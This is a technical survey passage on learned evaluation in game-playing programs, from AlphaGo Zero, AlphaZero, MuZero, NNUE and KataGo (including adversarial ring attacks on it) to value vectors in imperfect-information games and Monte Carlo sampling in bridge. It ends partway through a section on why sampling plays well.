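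Early in Game 5, AlphaGo made an exchange that let a group of its own stones die, and onlookers suspected another blunder. Fan Hui, who had access to the program's data, found that its estimated chance of winning had hardly moved. In *Challenge Match*, Fan puts the estimate at 56% after move 26, above 70% after move 68 and 92% at move 144. According to Hassabis, commentators still disagreed near the end about who was ahead. Lee resigned after 280 moves, and the network's evaluation had been more reliable than theirs. A move that looks foolish to experts is therefore poor evidence of an evaluation error, much weaker than a sudden collapse in the program's own estimate.

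DeepMind knew about the weakness before the match. According to Hsu's (2020) summary of an account by David Silver, the first author of the AlphaGo paper, holes in the program's play showed up in about one game in five, and Silver had predicted that AlphaGo might lose one game to Lee because of them. AlphaGo lost one of the five games, which fits that rate, but a sample this small would also fit many other rates.

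In *David Silver*, an episode of the Lex Fridman Podcast, Silver used the word "delusions" for positions that AlphaGo occasionally misunderstood and misevaluated. He traced them to the human data, the search and the learning algorithm, and argued that more rounds of self-play would fix them. Self-play can correct such an error if the program reaches a position that it wrongly evaluates as winning and loses the game, and if the next value network learns from the result. The version that played Lee Sedol had gone through only a few rounds of self-play, and it had started from human games.

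## Learned evaluation after AlphaGo, 2017–2026

The version of AlphaGo that beat Lee Sedol still relied on human games, hand-designed input features and rollouts. In 2017 DeepMind published AlphaGo Zero, which uses none of them. It starts from random weights, takes only the stones on the board and their recent history as input, and learns entirely by self-play. One network outputs both the move probabilities and the value of the position.

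### Search results as training targets

For a position $s$, the network computes $(\mathbf{p},v)=f_\theta(s)$, where $\mathbf{p}$ is the list of move probabilities and $v$ is the value for the player to move. The search follows AlphaGo's selection rule, but at each new leaf it runs the network once and uses $v$ alone as the leaf's value.

The larger change concerns how the policy learns. AlphaGo's self-play policy learned only from who won. AlphaGo Zero instead runs a search of 1,600 simulations before every move and turns the visit counts into probabilities:

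$$\pi_a=\frac{N(s,a)^{1/\tau}}{\sum_b N(s,b)^{1/\tau}}$$

For the first 30 moves $\tau=1$, so a move's probability is its share of the visits. After that $\tau$ is close to zero, and the program plays the most visited move. Random noise added to the root priors makes the search try some moves that the network rates as poor.

Because the search has looked ahead, $\pi$ usually favours stronger moves than $\mathbf{p}$ does. It can therefore serve as a training target for $\mathbf{p}$, with a separate target for every position. When the game ends, each position also receives the game's result $z$, as in AlphaGo's training. Training then reduces the loss

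$$l=(z-v)^2-\boldsymbol{\pi}^{\top}\log\mathbf{p}+c\,\|\theta\|^2$$

The first term is the squared error of the value. The second is smallest when $\mathbf{p}$ equals $\pi$. The third, with $c=10^{-4}$, penalizes large weights.

Suppose three moves received 1,200, 320 and 80 visits, so that $\pi=(0.75, 0.20, 0.05)$, while the network had given them probabilities of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1. The network estimated the position's value as $v=0.2$, and the player to move won. The value term is $(1-0.2)^2=0.64$. The policy term is 0.82, and it would fall to 0.69 if the network matched the search exactly. A training step therefore raises $v$ and shifts probability toward the first move.

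The next round of self-play uses the improved network, which strengthens the search and so produces better targets. This is policy iteration, with the search as the improvement step. As in the version that played Lee, the value output learns from games played with search.

AlphaGo's first value network memorised results when it was trained on whole games. AlphaGo Zero also trained on whole games, but it had a constant supply of new ones. Its first run drew about 1.4 billion training positions from 4.9 million games, or roughly 290 per game, so the network saw each position only once or twice on average. Silver and colleagues also credit the joint network, whose internal features have to serve both move prediction and evaluation. In a test on fixed data, joining the two networks slightly lowered move-prediction accuracy but reduced the value error and added about 600 Elo points.

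### The network alone and with search

After 36 hours of training, AlphaGo Zero was stronger than the version of AlphaGo that had played Lee Sedol. After 72 hours, it beat that version 100–0 under the match conditions used in Seoul, running on 4 TPUs while its opponent used 48. A network of the same design trained on human games was better at predicting professionals' moves, but AlphaGo Zero was beating it within the first day of training.

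DeepMind then trained a network twice as deep for 40 days and compared programs at 5 seconds per move.

| Program | Elo rating |
|---|---|
| AlphaGo Zero, network and search | 5,185 |
| AlphaGo Master, a similar program that began from human games | 4,858 |
| AlphaGo Lee | 3,739 |
| AlphaGo Fan | 3,144 |
| AlphaGo Zero, network alone | 3,055 |

Without search, the network played its most probable move and was almost as strong as the distributed program that had beaten Fan Hui, which used search. Adding search raised its rating by 2,130 points. Taken literally, a gap that large means the network alone would win about one game in 200,000 against the version with search, although ratings so far apart are extrapolations.

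### AlphaZero and MuZero

Chess and shogi (Japanese chess) seemed less suited to the method. Go's rules are the same everywhere on the board, whereas pawns move only forward and a chess queen can cross the board in one move. Shogi players can also return captured pieces to the board. The textbook *Learning to Play* (2026) puts the number of shogi positions at $10^{71}$, compared with $10^{47}$ for chess.

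*Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) adapts AlphaGo Zero's method to chess and shogi with few changes. The new program, AlphaZero, counts a draw as $z=0$ and does not rotate or reflect positions. It updates one network continuously, whereas AlphaGo Zero adopted a new network only if it won more than 55% of 400 test games against the old one. DeepMind trained a separate network for each game with nearly identical settings, then played 100-game matches at one minute per move.

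| Game | Opponent | Wins | Draws | Losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | Stockfish | 28 | 72 | 0 |
| Shogi | Elmo | 90 | 2 | 8 |
| Go | AlphaGo Zero after 3 days of training | 60 | – | 40 |

AlphaZero examined 80,000 chess positions a second and Stockfish 70 million. Stockfish's evaluation at the time was a weighted sum of hand-written features, a much richer version of Shannon's formula. The two programs differed in both evaluation and search, so their match could not show which of these differences had decided the result.

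AlphaZero still uses the rules of the game to work out the position after each move in its search tree. MuZero, which DeepMind's Julian Schrittwieser and colleagues introduced in 2019, learns a substitute for those rules. One function turns the current board $o$ into an internal state $x_0$, which is a list of numbers. A second takes a state and a move and returns the next state and any immediate reward $r$. A third returns move probabilities and a value:

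$$x_0=h(o),\qquad (r_k,x_k)=g(x_{k-1},a_k),\qquad (\mathbf{p}_k,v_k)=f(x_k)$$

During training, MuZero applies $g$ once for each of five consecutive moves from a real game, then adjusts all three functions so that each $\mathbf{p}_k$ and $v_k$ matches the search probabilities and the outcome recorded for the real position. The state $x_k$ only has to contain what the predictions need, so it need not describe the board. MuZero matched AlphaZero in chess and shogi and slightly surpassed it in Go. It also learned Atari video games, in which rewards arrive during play and the program has no rules to search with.

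### A learned evaluation in alpha-beta search

Stockfish uses alpha-beta search, a form of minimax that skips moves that cannot change the result. In Shannon's example, White's move A is worth +1. Black's first reply to B leads to −7, so B is worth at most −7, which is worse than A, and the program skips Black's other two replies. The same happens with C, so the search evaluates five leaves instead of nine. Alpha-beta search gets its strength from examining enormous numbers of positions, which leaves no time to run a network as large as AlphaZero's.

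Yu Nasu, a Japanese shogi programmer, solved this in 2018 with a design called NNUE, for "efficiently updatable neural network" (the letters are in reverse order). Stockfish adopted it in 2020. Its inputs are yes-or-no facts such as "White's king is on g1 and White has a knight on f3". Stockfish's first version had about 41,000 such facts for each side, of which at most 30 are true at once. The first layer adds up one list of weights $w_i$ for each fact in the set $A$ of true facts:

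$$h=b+\sum_{i\in A}w_i$$

where $b$ is a constant list. If the knight moves from f3 to e5, one fact becomes false and another becomes true, so the program can compute the new sum from the old one:

$$h'=h-w_{\text{knight f3}}+w_{\text{knight e5}}$$

A capture requires one more subtraction, and the program must recompute a side's sum only when that side's king moves. The remaining layers are small enough to run quickly on an ordinary processor.

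Stockfish 16.1 removed the hand-written evaluation. Stockfish 18, released in 2026, can search more than 500 million positions a second on the fastest hardware. Its developers report training its networks on over 100 billion positions of evaluation data from the slower networks of Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program modelled on AlphaZero. Stockfish's success shows that a learned evaluation does not need Monte Carlo tree search.

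### The strongest programs in 2026

Stockfish 19, the latest major version, gained up to 44 Elo points over version 18, and its developers say it consistently wins engine championships. Leela Chess Zero keeps AlphaZero's type of search but has used transformers, the kind of network behind language models, since 2022. In *Lc0 Blog Post*, Matovic quotes Leela's developers, who rate their best transformer nearly 300 Elo points above their best convolutional network when both choose moves without search.

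KataGo, which David Wu published in 2019, is the strongest open-source Go program. It combines Monte Carlo search with a joint network and trains by self-play. Its network also learns to predict who will own each point of the board at the end of the game. This gives it 361 labels per game in addition to the winner, which is one reason KataGo learned far more from each game than earlier programs did. By July 2026, volunteers' computers had contributed 95 million training games to its public run. That month its developers released the first official version to support transformers, which they describe as stronger and more efficient than all earlier models.

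In July 2026 Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked Go player, beat KataGo 2–1 with a two-stone handicap. According to 羊城晚报's *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (2026), a Chinese newspaper report on the second game, the handicap was worth about 17 points, KataGo had 20 seconds per move, and it could not calculate while Shin was thinking. Shin chose openings that settled large areas early and then protected his lead. The result is a rough measure of the gap between KataGo and the best human under those limits, but it does not identify a particular error in the network's evaluation.

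### The cyclic-group blind spot

Much weaker players have beaten KataGo without a handicap by steering it into positions that its network misjudges. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained an adversary program solely to beat a fixed copy of KataGo. The adversary could run KataGo's network on any position but not see the network's weights. It learned only from its own moves, and its search used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies.

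Their first adversary won 99.9% of games against KataGo playing without search by tricking it into passing too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead on points. After the researchers added a rule against such passes, this adversary lost all 1,000 test games. They then trained a second adversary against the corrected program, using about 14% as much computation as KataGo's training.

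The new adversary led KataGo into building a large ring of connected stones around some of the adversary's own, then surrounded the ring and captured it. Against KataGo without the passing rule, it won 97.3% of 1,000 games when KataGo used 4,096 simulations per move, enough to play well beyond the level of the best humans. The adversary's win rate fell to 82% at a million simulations and 72% at ten million, each over 50 games, but ten million simulations can take over an hour per move on a powerful home computer.

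These wins give a lower bound on KataGo's exploitability. If a win counts as 1 and a loss as −1, and the players take each colour equally often, the adversary's 97.3% win rate means that KataGo loses about 0.95 per game compared with perfect play, out of a possible 1. The adversary lost to human amateurs, so it had found a specific weakness in KataGo rather than a better way to play Go.

KataGo's value output was badly wrong in these games. It typically put KataGo's chance of winning above 99% for most of the game and then collapsed, often one move before the capture. The drop resembles AlphaGo's in game 4 against Lee, but here the researchers could reproduce the error at will. A Go expert on the team learned the method from the game records and, without computer help, won more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot. In one case, the expert won even after giving the bot nine handicap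 stones.

### Attempts at defence

In December 2022 KataGo's developers began starting 0.08% of its self-play games from positions of this type. The original adversary soon stopped winning, but after further training it won 47% of its games against a May 2023 version of KataGo using 4,096 simulations.

In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested later versions of this defence and two others. For the second defence, they alternated for nine rounds between training an adversary and training KataGo against it. Each final program resisted the attacks it had trained on but lost to new ones.

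| Defence | New adversary's method | KataGo's simulations per move | Adversary's wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Practice positions, to December 2023 | Exploits a rule against repeating positions | 512 | 91% |
| Practice positions, to December 2023 | Ring | 4,096 | 65% |
| Practice positions, to May 2024 | Larger ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Ring, adversary from the final round | 65,536 | 42% |
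| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Ring, adversary trained separately | 512 | 81% |

The separately trained adversary needed less than 5% of the computation spent on the defended program. Humans see only slight differences between the rings and can defend against them equally easily, but the defended networks had not learned the general pattern.

The third defence replaced the convolutional network, which analyses the board by combining small local patterns, with a transformer, which can relate distant points directly. The new program played at professional level but still lost to the original ring attack. Convolution is therefore unlikely to be the cause of the weakness, and there is little reason to expect that KataGo's move to transformers will remove it. Tseng and colleagues suspect that the weakness comes from self-play, since a program that plays only opponents with the same misjudgment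 rarely loses a game because of it.

### An error measured against a correct value

Once the ring cannot be saved and the game is lost, the correct value of a cyclic position is $v^*=-1$ for KataGo, whatever its network returns and whoever is playing. The network's estimate of a 99% chance of winning corresponds to an output of 0.98, so its error is 1.98 out of a possible 2. More search or better training can reduce this error because the correct value is fixed.

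Computers can work out the true result of every chess position with five pieces, so researchers can check a program's moves there exactly. *Analysing KataGo* (2024) describes a study that compared Leela Chess Zero's moves with perfect play in such endgames. More training and deeper search both helped it find more of the best moves, but even the strongest network with deep search got some five-piece positions wrong. In a few cases, the network's first choice was correct but a small search changed it to a wrong move.

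Nobody has completely solved Go on the 9-by-9 board, but longer computation has mostly supported earlier estimates. *KataGo 9x9 Opening Books update* (2026) reports that a much larger analysis moved most of the clearly inferior moves closer to a 0% or 100% chance of winning, while most lines rated as draws remained draws. Some estimates changed a lot, as expected when a deeper search corrects an error.

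Programs for hidden-information games have used these evaluators too, for example by guessing the hidden pieces and evaluating the position as if everyone could see it. Poor estimates are only part of the difficulty in those games, because a position's value also depends on each player's range, meaning the probabilities of the different hidden pieces or cards that player could hold.

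## Why a position with hidden information has no single value

In a game with hidden information, the value of a position depends on how the players reached it, unlike in Go, where the value under perfect play is the same however they got there. The players' earlier choices affect which hidden cards or pieces are likely, and the best way to continue depends on those probabilities. A search that puts one fixed number at each leaf, as AlphaGo's does, can therefore fail even when every number is exact. A variant of Rock-Paper-Scissors shows how it fails and what an evaluator has to return instead.

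### A search that cannot find the right strategy

*Depth-Limited Solving for Imperfect-Information Games* (Brown, Sandholm and Amos, 2018) uses a version of Rock Paper Scissors in which a win is worth 2 points if either player chose Scissors and 1 point otherwise. Player 1 chooses first and keeps the choice hidden, like a card, while player 2 chooses. The table gives player 1's winnings.

| Player 1's choice | Player 2: Rock | Player 2: Paper | Player 2: Scissors |
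|---|---|---|---|
| Rock | 0 | −1 | +2 |
| Paper | +1 | 0 | −2 |
| Scissors | −2 | +2 | 0 |

The game has one equilibrium, in which each player chooses Rock 40% of the time, Paper 40% and Scissors 20%.

Suppose player 1 searches one ply ahead and takes the leaf values from this equilibrium. After Rock, player 2's replies give player 1 an average of $0.4\times0+0.4\times(-1)+0.2\times2=0$. The averages after Paper and Scissors are also 0, so the search gives every strategy the same value. Player 1 might choose Rock every time, and an opponent who noticed would play Paper and win a point in every game.

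In Go the same method gives perfect play when the leaf values are $v^*$. The leaf values in Rock-Paper-Scissors are calculated on the assumption that player 2 will keep playing 40/40/20 whatever player 1 does, and Brown, Sandholm and Amos blame the failure on that assumption. AlphaGo's value network also estimated values for a fixed policy beyond the leaf, but that policy could see the board and reply differently in each position. In Rock-Paper-Scissors player 2 cannot tell the three leaves apart and has to use the same strategy at all of them, and the best strategy depends on how often player 1 makes each choice.

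Letting player 2 reply to each leaf separately does not help. The leaves for Rock, Paper and Scissors would then be worth −1, −2 and −2, as if player 2 could see player 1's choice. The search would always pick Rock, with an expected loss of one point, although the equilibrium strategy loses nothing on average.

### The value as a function of the probabilities

Let player 1 choose Rock, Paper and Scissors with probabilities $r$, $p$ and $s$. If player 2 always replies with Rock, player 1 expects $0\cdot r+1\cdot p-2\cdot s=p-2s$. The other two columns of the table give $2s-r$ against Paper and $2r-2p$ against Scissors. A player 2 who knows the mix chooses the reply that is worst for player 1, so the mix is worth

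$$V(r,p,s)=\min(p-2s,\;2s-r,\;2r-2p)$$

At the uniform mix, the three expressions are $-1/3$, $1/3$ and 0, so $V=-1/3$. At the equilibrium mix, all three are 0, so $V=0$.

No mix does better, because weighting the three expressions by 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2 and adding them gives 0 for every mix. The smallest of the three can therefore never be above 0, and it equals 0 only when all three do, which requires $r=p=2s$. A one-ply search that maximizes $V$ finds exactly the 40/40/20 mix. The search is no deeper than before, but the evaluator now takes the probabilities as input.

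Sokota, D'Orazio and colleagues (2023) call this the backward dependence problem in *Abstracting Imperfect Information Away from Two-Player Zero-Sum Games*. It arises even when the players are on the same side. In their example, two partners score a point if they pick the same side of a coin, but the second partner cannot see the first one's choice. If the first chooses heads with probability $q$, the second can expect at most $\max(q,1-q)$ points, so the value of the second partner's decision depends on $q$.

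Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues (2025) point out in *Superhuman AI for Stratego Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning and Test-Time Search* that a position's value also depends on what a player would have done with other cards. A poker player's raise with a strong hand earns more if the player would also have raised with some weak hands, because the opponent then has a reason to call.

### One number for each hidden choice

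$V$ gives the value of a whole mix, but a search must also determine which choices to make more often. At the uniform mix, player 2's best reply is Rock, which gives player 1 $p-2s$. The coefficients $(0,1,-2)$ are player 1's expected winnings with Rock, Paper and Scissors against that reply. They form a value vector, with one value for each thing the player might be hiding. Weighting the entries by the mix's probabilities and adding them gives $V=(0+1-2)/3=-1/3$.

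The coefficients also determine how $V$ changes with the mix. If player 1 moves two percentage points from Scissors to Paper, $V$ rises by $0.02\times(1-(-2))=0.06$, from −0.333 to −0.273. This rate holds only while Rock is player 2's best reply. After 6.7 points have moved, the mix is about 33/40/27, $V$ is −0.133, and Scissors is an equally good reply. Beyond that point Scissors is the best reply and the value vector is $(2,-2,0)$, so moving more weight from Scissors to Paper lowers $V$.

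In the ReBeL paper, Brown and colleagues prove that the same relation holds in every two-player zero-sum game. For a holding $h$,

$$v_h=V+g_h$$

where $v_h$ is its entry in the value vector and $g_h$ is the rate at which $V$ changes as $h$ becomes more likely and the player's other holdings shrink in proportion. At the uniform mix the slopes for Rock, Paper and Scissors are $1/3$, $4/3$ and $-5/3$. Adding $V=-1/3$ to each gives 0, 1 and −2.

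The shape of $V$ makes these slopes useful. Wiggers, Oliehoek and Roijers (2016), in *Structure in the Value Function of Two-Player Zero-Sum Games of Incomplete Information*, had shown that, as a function of player 1's probabilities, the value is the minimum of a set of linear functions, one for each strategy of player 2:

$$V=\min_{\sigma_2}\sum_h \beta_1(h)\,v(h;\sigma_2)$$

Here $\beta_1(h)$ is the probability that player 1 holds $h$, and $v(h;\sigma_2)$ is the most player 1 can expect to win with $h$ against $\sigma_2$. As a function of player 1's probabilities, $V$ is a minimum of linear functions, so it is concave and every local maximum is a global maximum. As a function of player 2's probabilities, $V$ is a maximum of linear functions, so it is convex.

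A search can therefore approach the equilibrium by repeatedly getting the value vector and adjusting the mix. The table shows the first four steps using regret matching, CFR's usual update rule. After each step, the program calculates how much better or worse each choice would have done than the whole mix and adds the difference to that choice's running total. The next mix uses the choices with positive totals, in proportion to those totals.

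| Step | Mix (Rock, Paper, Scissors) | Value vector | $V$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.33, 0.33, 0.33 | (0, 1, −2) | −0.33 |
| 2 | 0.20, 0.80, 0 | (2, −2, 0) | −1.20 |
| 3 | 0.87, 0.13, 0 | (−1, 0, 2) | −0.87 |
| 4 | 0.47, 0.19, 0.33 | (0, 1, −2) | −0.47 |

The individual mixes vary widely and are all worse than the starting one. As usual with CFR, the answer is their average, which after four steps is 47% Rock, 36% Paper and 17% Scissors. This average is worth −0.14, and with more steps it approaches 40/40/20.

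### Values for choices that a player never makes

Player 1 never chose Scissors in the second and third steps. Scissors returned in the fourth only because the value vectors still had an entry for how well it would have done. This entry is a counterfactual value, which is what a player would expect to win with a given holding if that player had played to reach this point. (CFR programs also multiply it by the probability that the opponent and chance allow the game to reach this point.) If the evaluator had returned a large negative number for Scissors, player 1 would have kept mixing only Rock and Paper, and the best such mix, 40% Rock and 60% Paper, loses 0.4 points a game.

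A solver can easily get these entries wrong. An equilibrium restricts play only with holdings that have a positive probability, so players can act absurdly with the others without affecting the result. Kovařík and colleagues show how this can cause harm in a two-round game. In the first round, player 2 pays player 1 a point if both choose the same side of a coin (very slightly more if both choose heads), and otherwise player 1 pays player 2 a point. In the second round, player 1 can either do nothing or hand over 1,000 points.

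Player 1 should do nothing. But suppose the evaluator assumes that player 1 would hand over the 1,000 points after any first-round choice that player 1 currently never makes. After one update, player 1 always plays heads and player 2 always plays tails, so player 1 loses a point every game. Switching to tails would win a point, but the evaluator values it at −999, so player 1 never switches. The search settles on this very bad strategy even though the evaluator's values are correct for every position the current strategies reach. Brown and colleagues avoid this by defining each entry as the value of the best play with that holding, even when the holding has probability 0.

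### Several correct vectors for one mix

At the 40/40/20 equilibrium mix, player 2's three replies are equally good, and each has its own value vector: $(0,1,-2)$, $(-1,0,2)$ and $(2,-2,0)$. Each vector averages to 0 under that mix, so each is correct. Player 2 may also mix the replies, so any weighted average of the three vectors is correct too.

If player 2 mixes them 40/40/20, the vector is $(0,0,0)$. The one-ply search used these as its leaf values. They are a correct value vector for the equilibrium mix, but the search failed because it used them for every mix.

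Solved training examples may therefore give the same input different correct labels. This alone does little harm. If half the labels are $(0,1,-2)$ and half are $(-1,0,2)$, a network trained to minimize squared error will learn their average, $(-0.5,0.5,0)$, which is also correct. In general, the correct vectors for a player form a convex set, so any average of them is also correct. Kovařík and colleagues leave open whether averaging is always safe for functions that assign a value to every combination of the two players' holdings, but they report no trouble from it in practice.

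They also note that a player's values are unique whenever the opponent has only one optimal way to continue. In modified Rock-Paper-Scissors, player 2 has a single best reply to almost all of player 1's mixes. The exceptions are the mixes where two or three replies tie for best, including the equilibrium that the search is meant to find.

Near these ties, the value vector changes abruptly. At a mix of 41/40/19, player 2's best reply is Paper and the entry for Scissors is 2. At 40/39/21, the best reply is Rock and the entry is −2. $V$ is −0.03 in both cases. It changes continuously with the mix, but its slopes jump. A neural network whose output varies smoothly can only approximate such a jump.

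### Turning a hidden-information game into a visible one

In Rock-Paper-Scissors, the position had a single value once its description included player 1's mix. Brown and colleagues extend this to whole games by imagining a referee. Their example is a simple card game in which each player receives one of 52 cards and, on each turn, folds, calls or raises.

In the referee's version, the players cannot see even their own cards. On each turn, the acting player announces the probability of folding, calling and raising for every card they might hold. The referee, who can see the cards, picks an action using the probabilities announced for the player's actual card and tells both players the action. Both then use Bayes' rule to update the probability of each card the acting player might hold, as after the raise in the dice game. They do the same calculation, so neither knows anything the other does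 not.

A position in the referee's game is a public belief state, which consists of the public state and both players' ranges. In the card game, the ranges are 104 probabilities, one for each of the 52 cards each player might hold. A move consists of 156 probabilities, one for each of three actions with each of the 52 cards. Under equilibrium play, every public belief state has exactly one value, as every position in Go does. A public state alone has no single value, because the same bets and face-up cards are compatible with many different ranges. In Go, each player has only one possible holding, so a public belief state is the board position.

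The idea comes from the control of systems such as sensor networks and power grids, where several controllers share one goal but see different data. In *Decentralized Stochastic Control with Partial History Sharing*, Nayyar, Mahajan and Teneketzis (2012) imagine a coordinator who sees only what all the controllers know and gives each one a rule for turning its private data into an action. In their small example, two controllers both see a shared bit, each also sees a private bit, and each chooses between two actions. Each controller has 16 strategies, so a direct search would test $16\times16=256$ pairs. The coordinator can handle each value of the shared bit separately, testing 16 pairs of rules for each, or 32 in all.

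Nayyar and colleagues show that, for players on the same side, the best solution to the coordinator's problem is also the best solution to the original one. Between opponents, the referee's game has the same value as the original, but an equilibrium of one is not always an equilibrium of the other. In the referee's version of modified Rock-Paper-Scissors, player 1 announces a mix of 40% Rock, 40% Paper and 20% Scissors, and every reply by player 2 is then equally good. Always playing Scissors is therefore part of an equilibrium, since player 2 would hear about any change in player 1's mix and could respond to it. In the original game there is no announcement, so player 1 could switch to Rock and win 2 points every time, the most the game allows.

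Sokota, D'Orazio and colleagues prove that equilibria of the referee's game can be as exploitable in the original game as any strategy. For the same reason, it is unsafe for a program to compute its reply during play from an assumed range for its opponent. They solve this by giving both players a small bonus for randomizing, of size $\alpha$. Each subgame then has only one equilibrium, and the equilibrium of the referee's game is also an equilibrium of the original game with the same bonus. Without the bonus, it is only an approximate equilibrium, with exploitability of at most $\alpha T|\log\epsilon|$, where $T$ is the number of moves and $\epsilon$ is the smallest probability in a reference strategy. For modified Rock-Paper-Scissors with $\alpha=0.01$ and a uniform reference strategy, this bound is $0.01\times2\times\log 3$, or about 0.02 points a game.

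In an experiment with modified Rock-Paper-Scissors, a solver without the bonus approached an equilibrium of the referee's game, but its strategy stayed highly exploitable in the original game. With a bonus that gradually shrank, exploitability fell toward zero in both games. The experiments covered only very small games, leaving a comparison with full-scale poker programs to future work.

### The cost of including every holding

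A public belief state restores a single value for each position, but it makes the positions far more complicated. Go has finitely many positions, with at most a few hundred moves in each. In the referee's game, probabilities can take any value between 0 and 1, so there are infinitely many positions even for a given set of bets and cards. A search cannot try every move either, because each move is a long list of probabilities. Programs such as ReBeL avoid the problem by searching the original game with CFR and using public belief states only to evaluate the leaves.

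For heads-up Texas hold'em, ReBeL's value network takes as input both players' full ranges, 2,652 probabilities in all, and eight numbers for such things as the face-up cards and the size of the pot. In general, a value network needs the full ranges. Kovařík and colleagues prove that for any public state there is a game in which changing the probability of one situation changes the value of another.

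AlphaGo's value network returned one number, while ReBeL's returns a value vector, with one number for each of a player's 1,326 hands. In principle, a network that returned only $V$ would be enough, since a program could find the slopes of $V$ by changing the probability of each hand slightly and evaluating again. That would take more than a thousand evaluations instead of one. Brown and colleagues suggest that working from $V$ alone might eventually help in games with billions of possible holdings. A list of values for every combination of the two players' hands would be much longer than the value vector, with about 1.6 million entries before the flop.

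In Go, a leaf's value does not change during the search, so the network needs to evaluate it only once. In a search with CFR, the players' strategies change at every iteration, so the ranges at the leaves and their values change too. The best poker programs typically run between 100 and 1,000 iterations. At 1,000 iterations, a search with 100 leaf public states would need 100,000 evaluations. The network also has to be accurate for unrealistic ranges, like the 87% Rock in the third step above, because only the average strategy converges.

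All of these requirements grow with the number of possible holdings. In the board game Stratego, each player arranges 40 pieces and hides their types from the opponent. Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues put the number of possible arrangements at more than $10^{33}$, so no program could store a value vector with an entry for each one.

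## Averaging over guesses at the hidden information, 1998–2026

Guessing the hidden cards or pieces is the least computationally demanding way to evaluate a position with hidden information. A program deals them at random, evaluates the resulting position as if everyone could see it, repeats this for many deals, and averages the results. This method, called perfect-information Monte Carlo sampling (PIMC), doesn't need a separate value for every set of cards or pieces a player might hold, so it works even in a game as large as Stratego. It can also reuse any evaluator built for a game without hidden information.

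### Bridge

In bridge, four players in two partnerships hold 13 cards each. After an auction, one side tries to win a stated number of tricks, called the contract. A trick is one card from each player. The declarer plays that side's cards, and the declarer's partner lays their hand face up. The other three players therefore each see 26 cards at the start and have to guess how the other 26 are divided.

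Early bridge programs imitated human technique and played badly. GIB, which Matthew Ginsberg introduced in 1998, used search instead. Ginsberg (2001), in *GIB*, describes how it chooses a card:

1. Generate a set $D$ of deals, usually 50, that fit the auction and the cards played so far.
2. For each deal $d$ and each legal card $m$, compute $s(m,d)$, the result of playing $m$ if all four players could see every card and played perfectly from then on.
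3. Play the card with the largest weighted total, $\sum_{d\in D}w_d\,s(m,d)$.

GIB sets the weights $w_d$ using evidence from the play. If West would usually have played the king when holding it, and did not, GIB gives less weight to deals in which West has the king. The weighted deals give a rough estimate of West's range.

GIB solved each sampled deal exactly, taking about a second for a full deal, so it made no errors in evaluating positions where all the cards were visible. On 180 problems from a commercial training program, GIB solved 100 and its rival Bridge Baron solved 33. At the 1998 world championships, GIB entered a card-play contest against 34 of the best players in the world, led at the halfway mark, and finished twelfth. The other competitive bridge programs then adopted similar methods.

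### Strategy fusion

Averaging over guesses can give the wrong value even when the evaluator is exact. Suppose a player can stop and receive 0.6, or go on and choose left or right. A player who goes on receives 1 if the choice matches a hidden fair coin and 0 if it does not. A program using PIMC samples the coin and finds the best choice for each result, which always gives 1. It therefore values going on at 1 and goes on. But the player cannot see the coin, so going on is worth only 0.5 and stopping is better.

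Writing $h$ for the hidden state and $a$ for the later choice, the program has computed the left-hand quantity instead of the right-hand one:

$$\mathbb{E}_h\left[\max_a u(a,h)\right]=1\qquad\qquad \max_a\,\mathbb{E}_h\left[u(a,h)\right]=0.5$$

The left side lets the player choose a different action in each hidden state, although all those states belong to one information set. This error is called strategy fusion. The left side is never smaller than the right, so the program overestimates the value of its later decisions. More samples do not help, because every sample gives 1.

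Frank and Basin studied these problems in bridge in *Search in Games with Incomplete Information* (1996), and in a 1998 journal article they named strategy fusion and a second error, non-locality. In Ginsberg's example of strategy fusion, one way of playing a hand works if West has a certain queen, another works if East has it, a third postpones the guess, and a fourth works wherever the queen is. GIB rated the third and fourth as equally certain to succeed and picked between them at random.

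Strategy fusion only sometimes leads to a wrong move. If stopping were worth 0.4 in the coin game, going on would be correct, and the program would choose it despite overestimating its value. The program chooses wrongly when stopping is worth between 0.5 and 1.

### Non-locality and the value of information

Non-locality, already seen in Rock-Paper-Scissors, means that a decision's value depends on more than the play that follows it. Suppose only the opponent can see the coin. On heads, the opponent can win at once by ending the game. On tails, ending the game would lose, so the opponent lets the player guess. A player who gets to guess should therefore always choose tails. But a program that samples heads and tails equally often rates the two guesses the same and picks one at random.

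Weighting the samples, as GIB does, reduces this error if the program can predict how the opponent would have acted with each possible hand. GIB's weights are approximate because Ginsberg found it impractical to run the program's whole card-play search on every past decision in every sampled deal. Even perfect weights would not reduce strategy fusion.

PIMC also gives a program no reason to gather information. Suppose the player in the coin game can give up 0.1 to look at the coin before choosing. Looking is then worth 0.9, stopping 0.6 and guessing blind 0.5. The program values looking and stopping correctly, but it rates guessing blind at 1 because the coin is visible in every sample. It therefore guesses blind, which is the worst option. Russell and Norvig's textbook, *Artificial Intelligence*, calls the method "averaging over clairvoyancy". *Lifting Model Sampling for General Game Playing*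 reports the same failure at a competition for programs that play games from a description of their rules.

Averaging also assigns no value to hiding information, because in each sample the opponent can already see everything. Bridge experts sometimes avoid a bid because it would reveal too much to the defenders, and Ginsberg notes that GIB's bidding method does not account for this.

Researchers found partial fixes for bridge. *Finding Optimal Strategies for Imperfect Information Games* (Frank, Basin and Matsubara, 1998) introduced payoff-reduction minimaxing, which solved over 95% of a set of bridge problems, compared with 66% for Monte Carlo sampling. According to Ginsberg, Frank's methods could handle only endings of 16 cards. Ginsberg's program, GIB, replaced the number at each position with the set of deals in which the declarer could still make the contract, and it could solve endings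 of about 32 cards exactly. This method still assumed that the defenders saw every card, and it gained only 0.1 International Match Points per deal, compared with a gap of about 1.5 points per deal between an expert and an average club player.

### When sampling plays well

Long, Sturtevant and colleagues (2010), in *Understanding the Success of Perfect Information Monte Carlo Sampling in Game Tree Search*, asked why a method with such plain faults played so well. They generated small artificial games with two moves at each decision, eight decisions in a row, and eight possible private situations for each player. A win was worth 1 and a loss −1. For each setting they created 10,000 games and had PIMC and a random player compete against a near-equilibrium strategy computed with CFR. They varied three properties:

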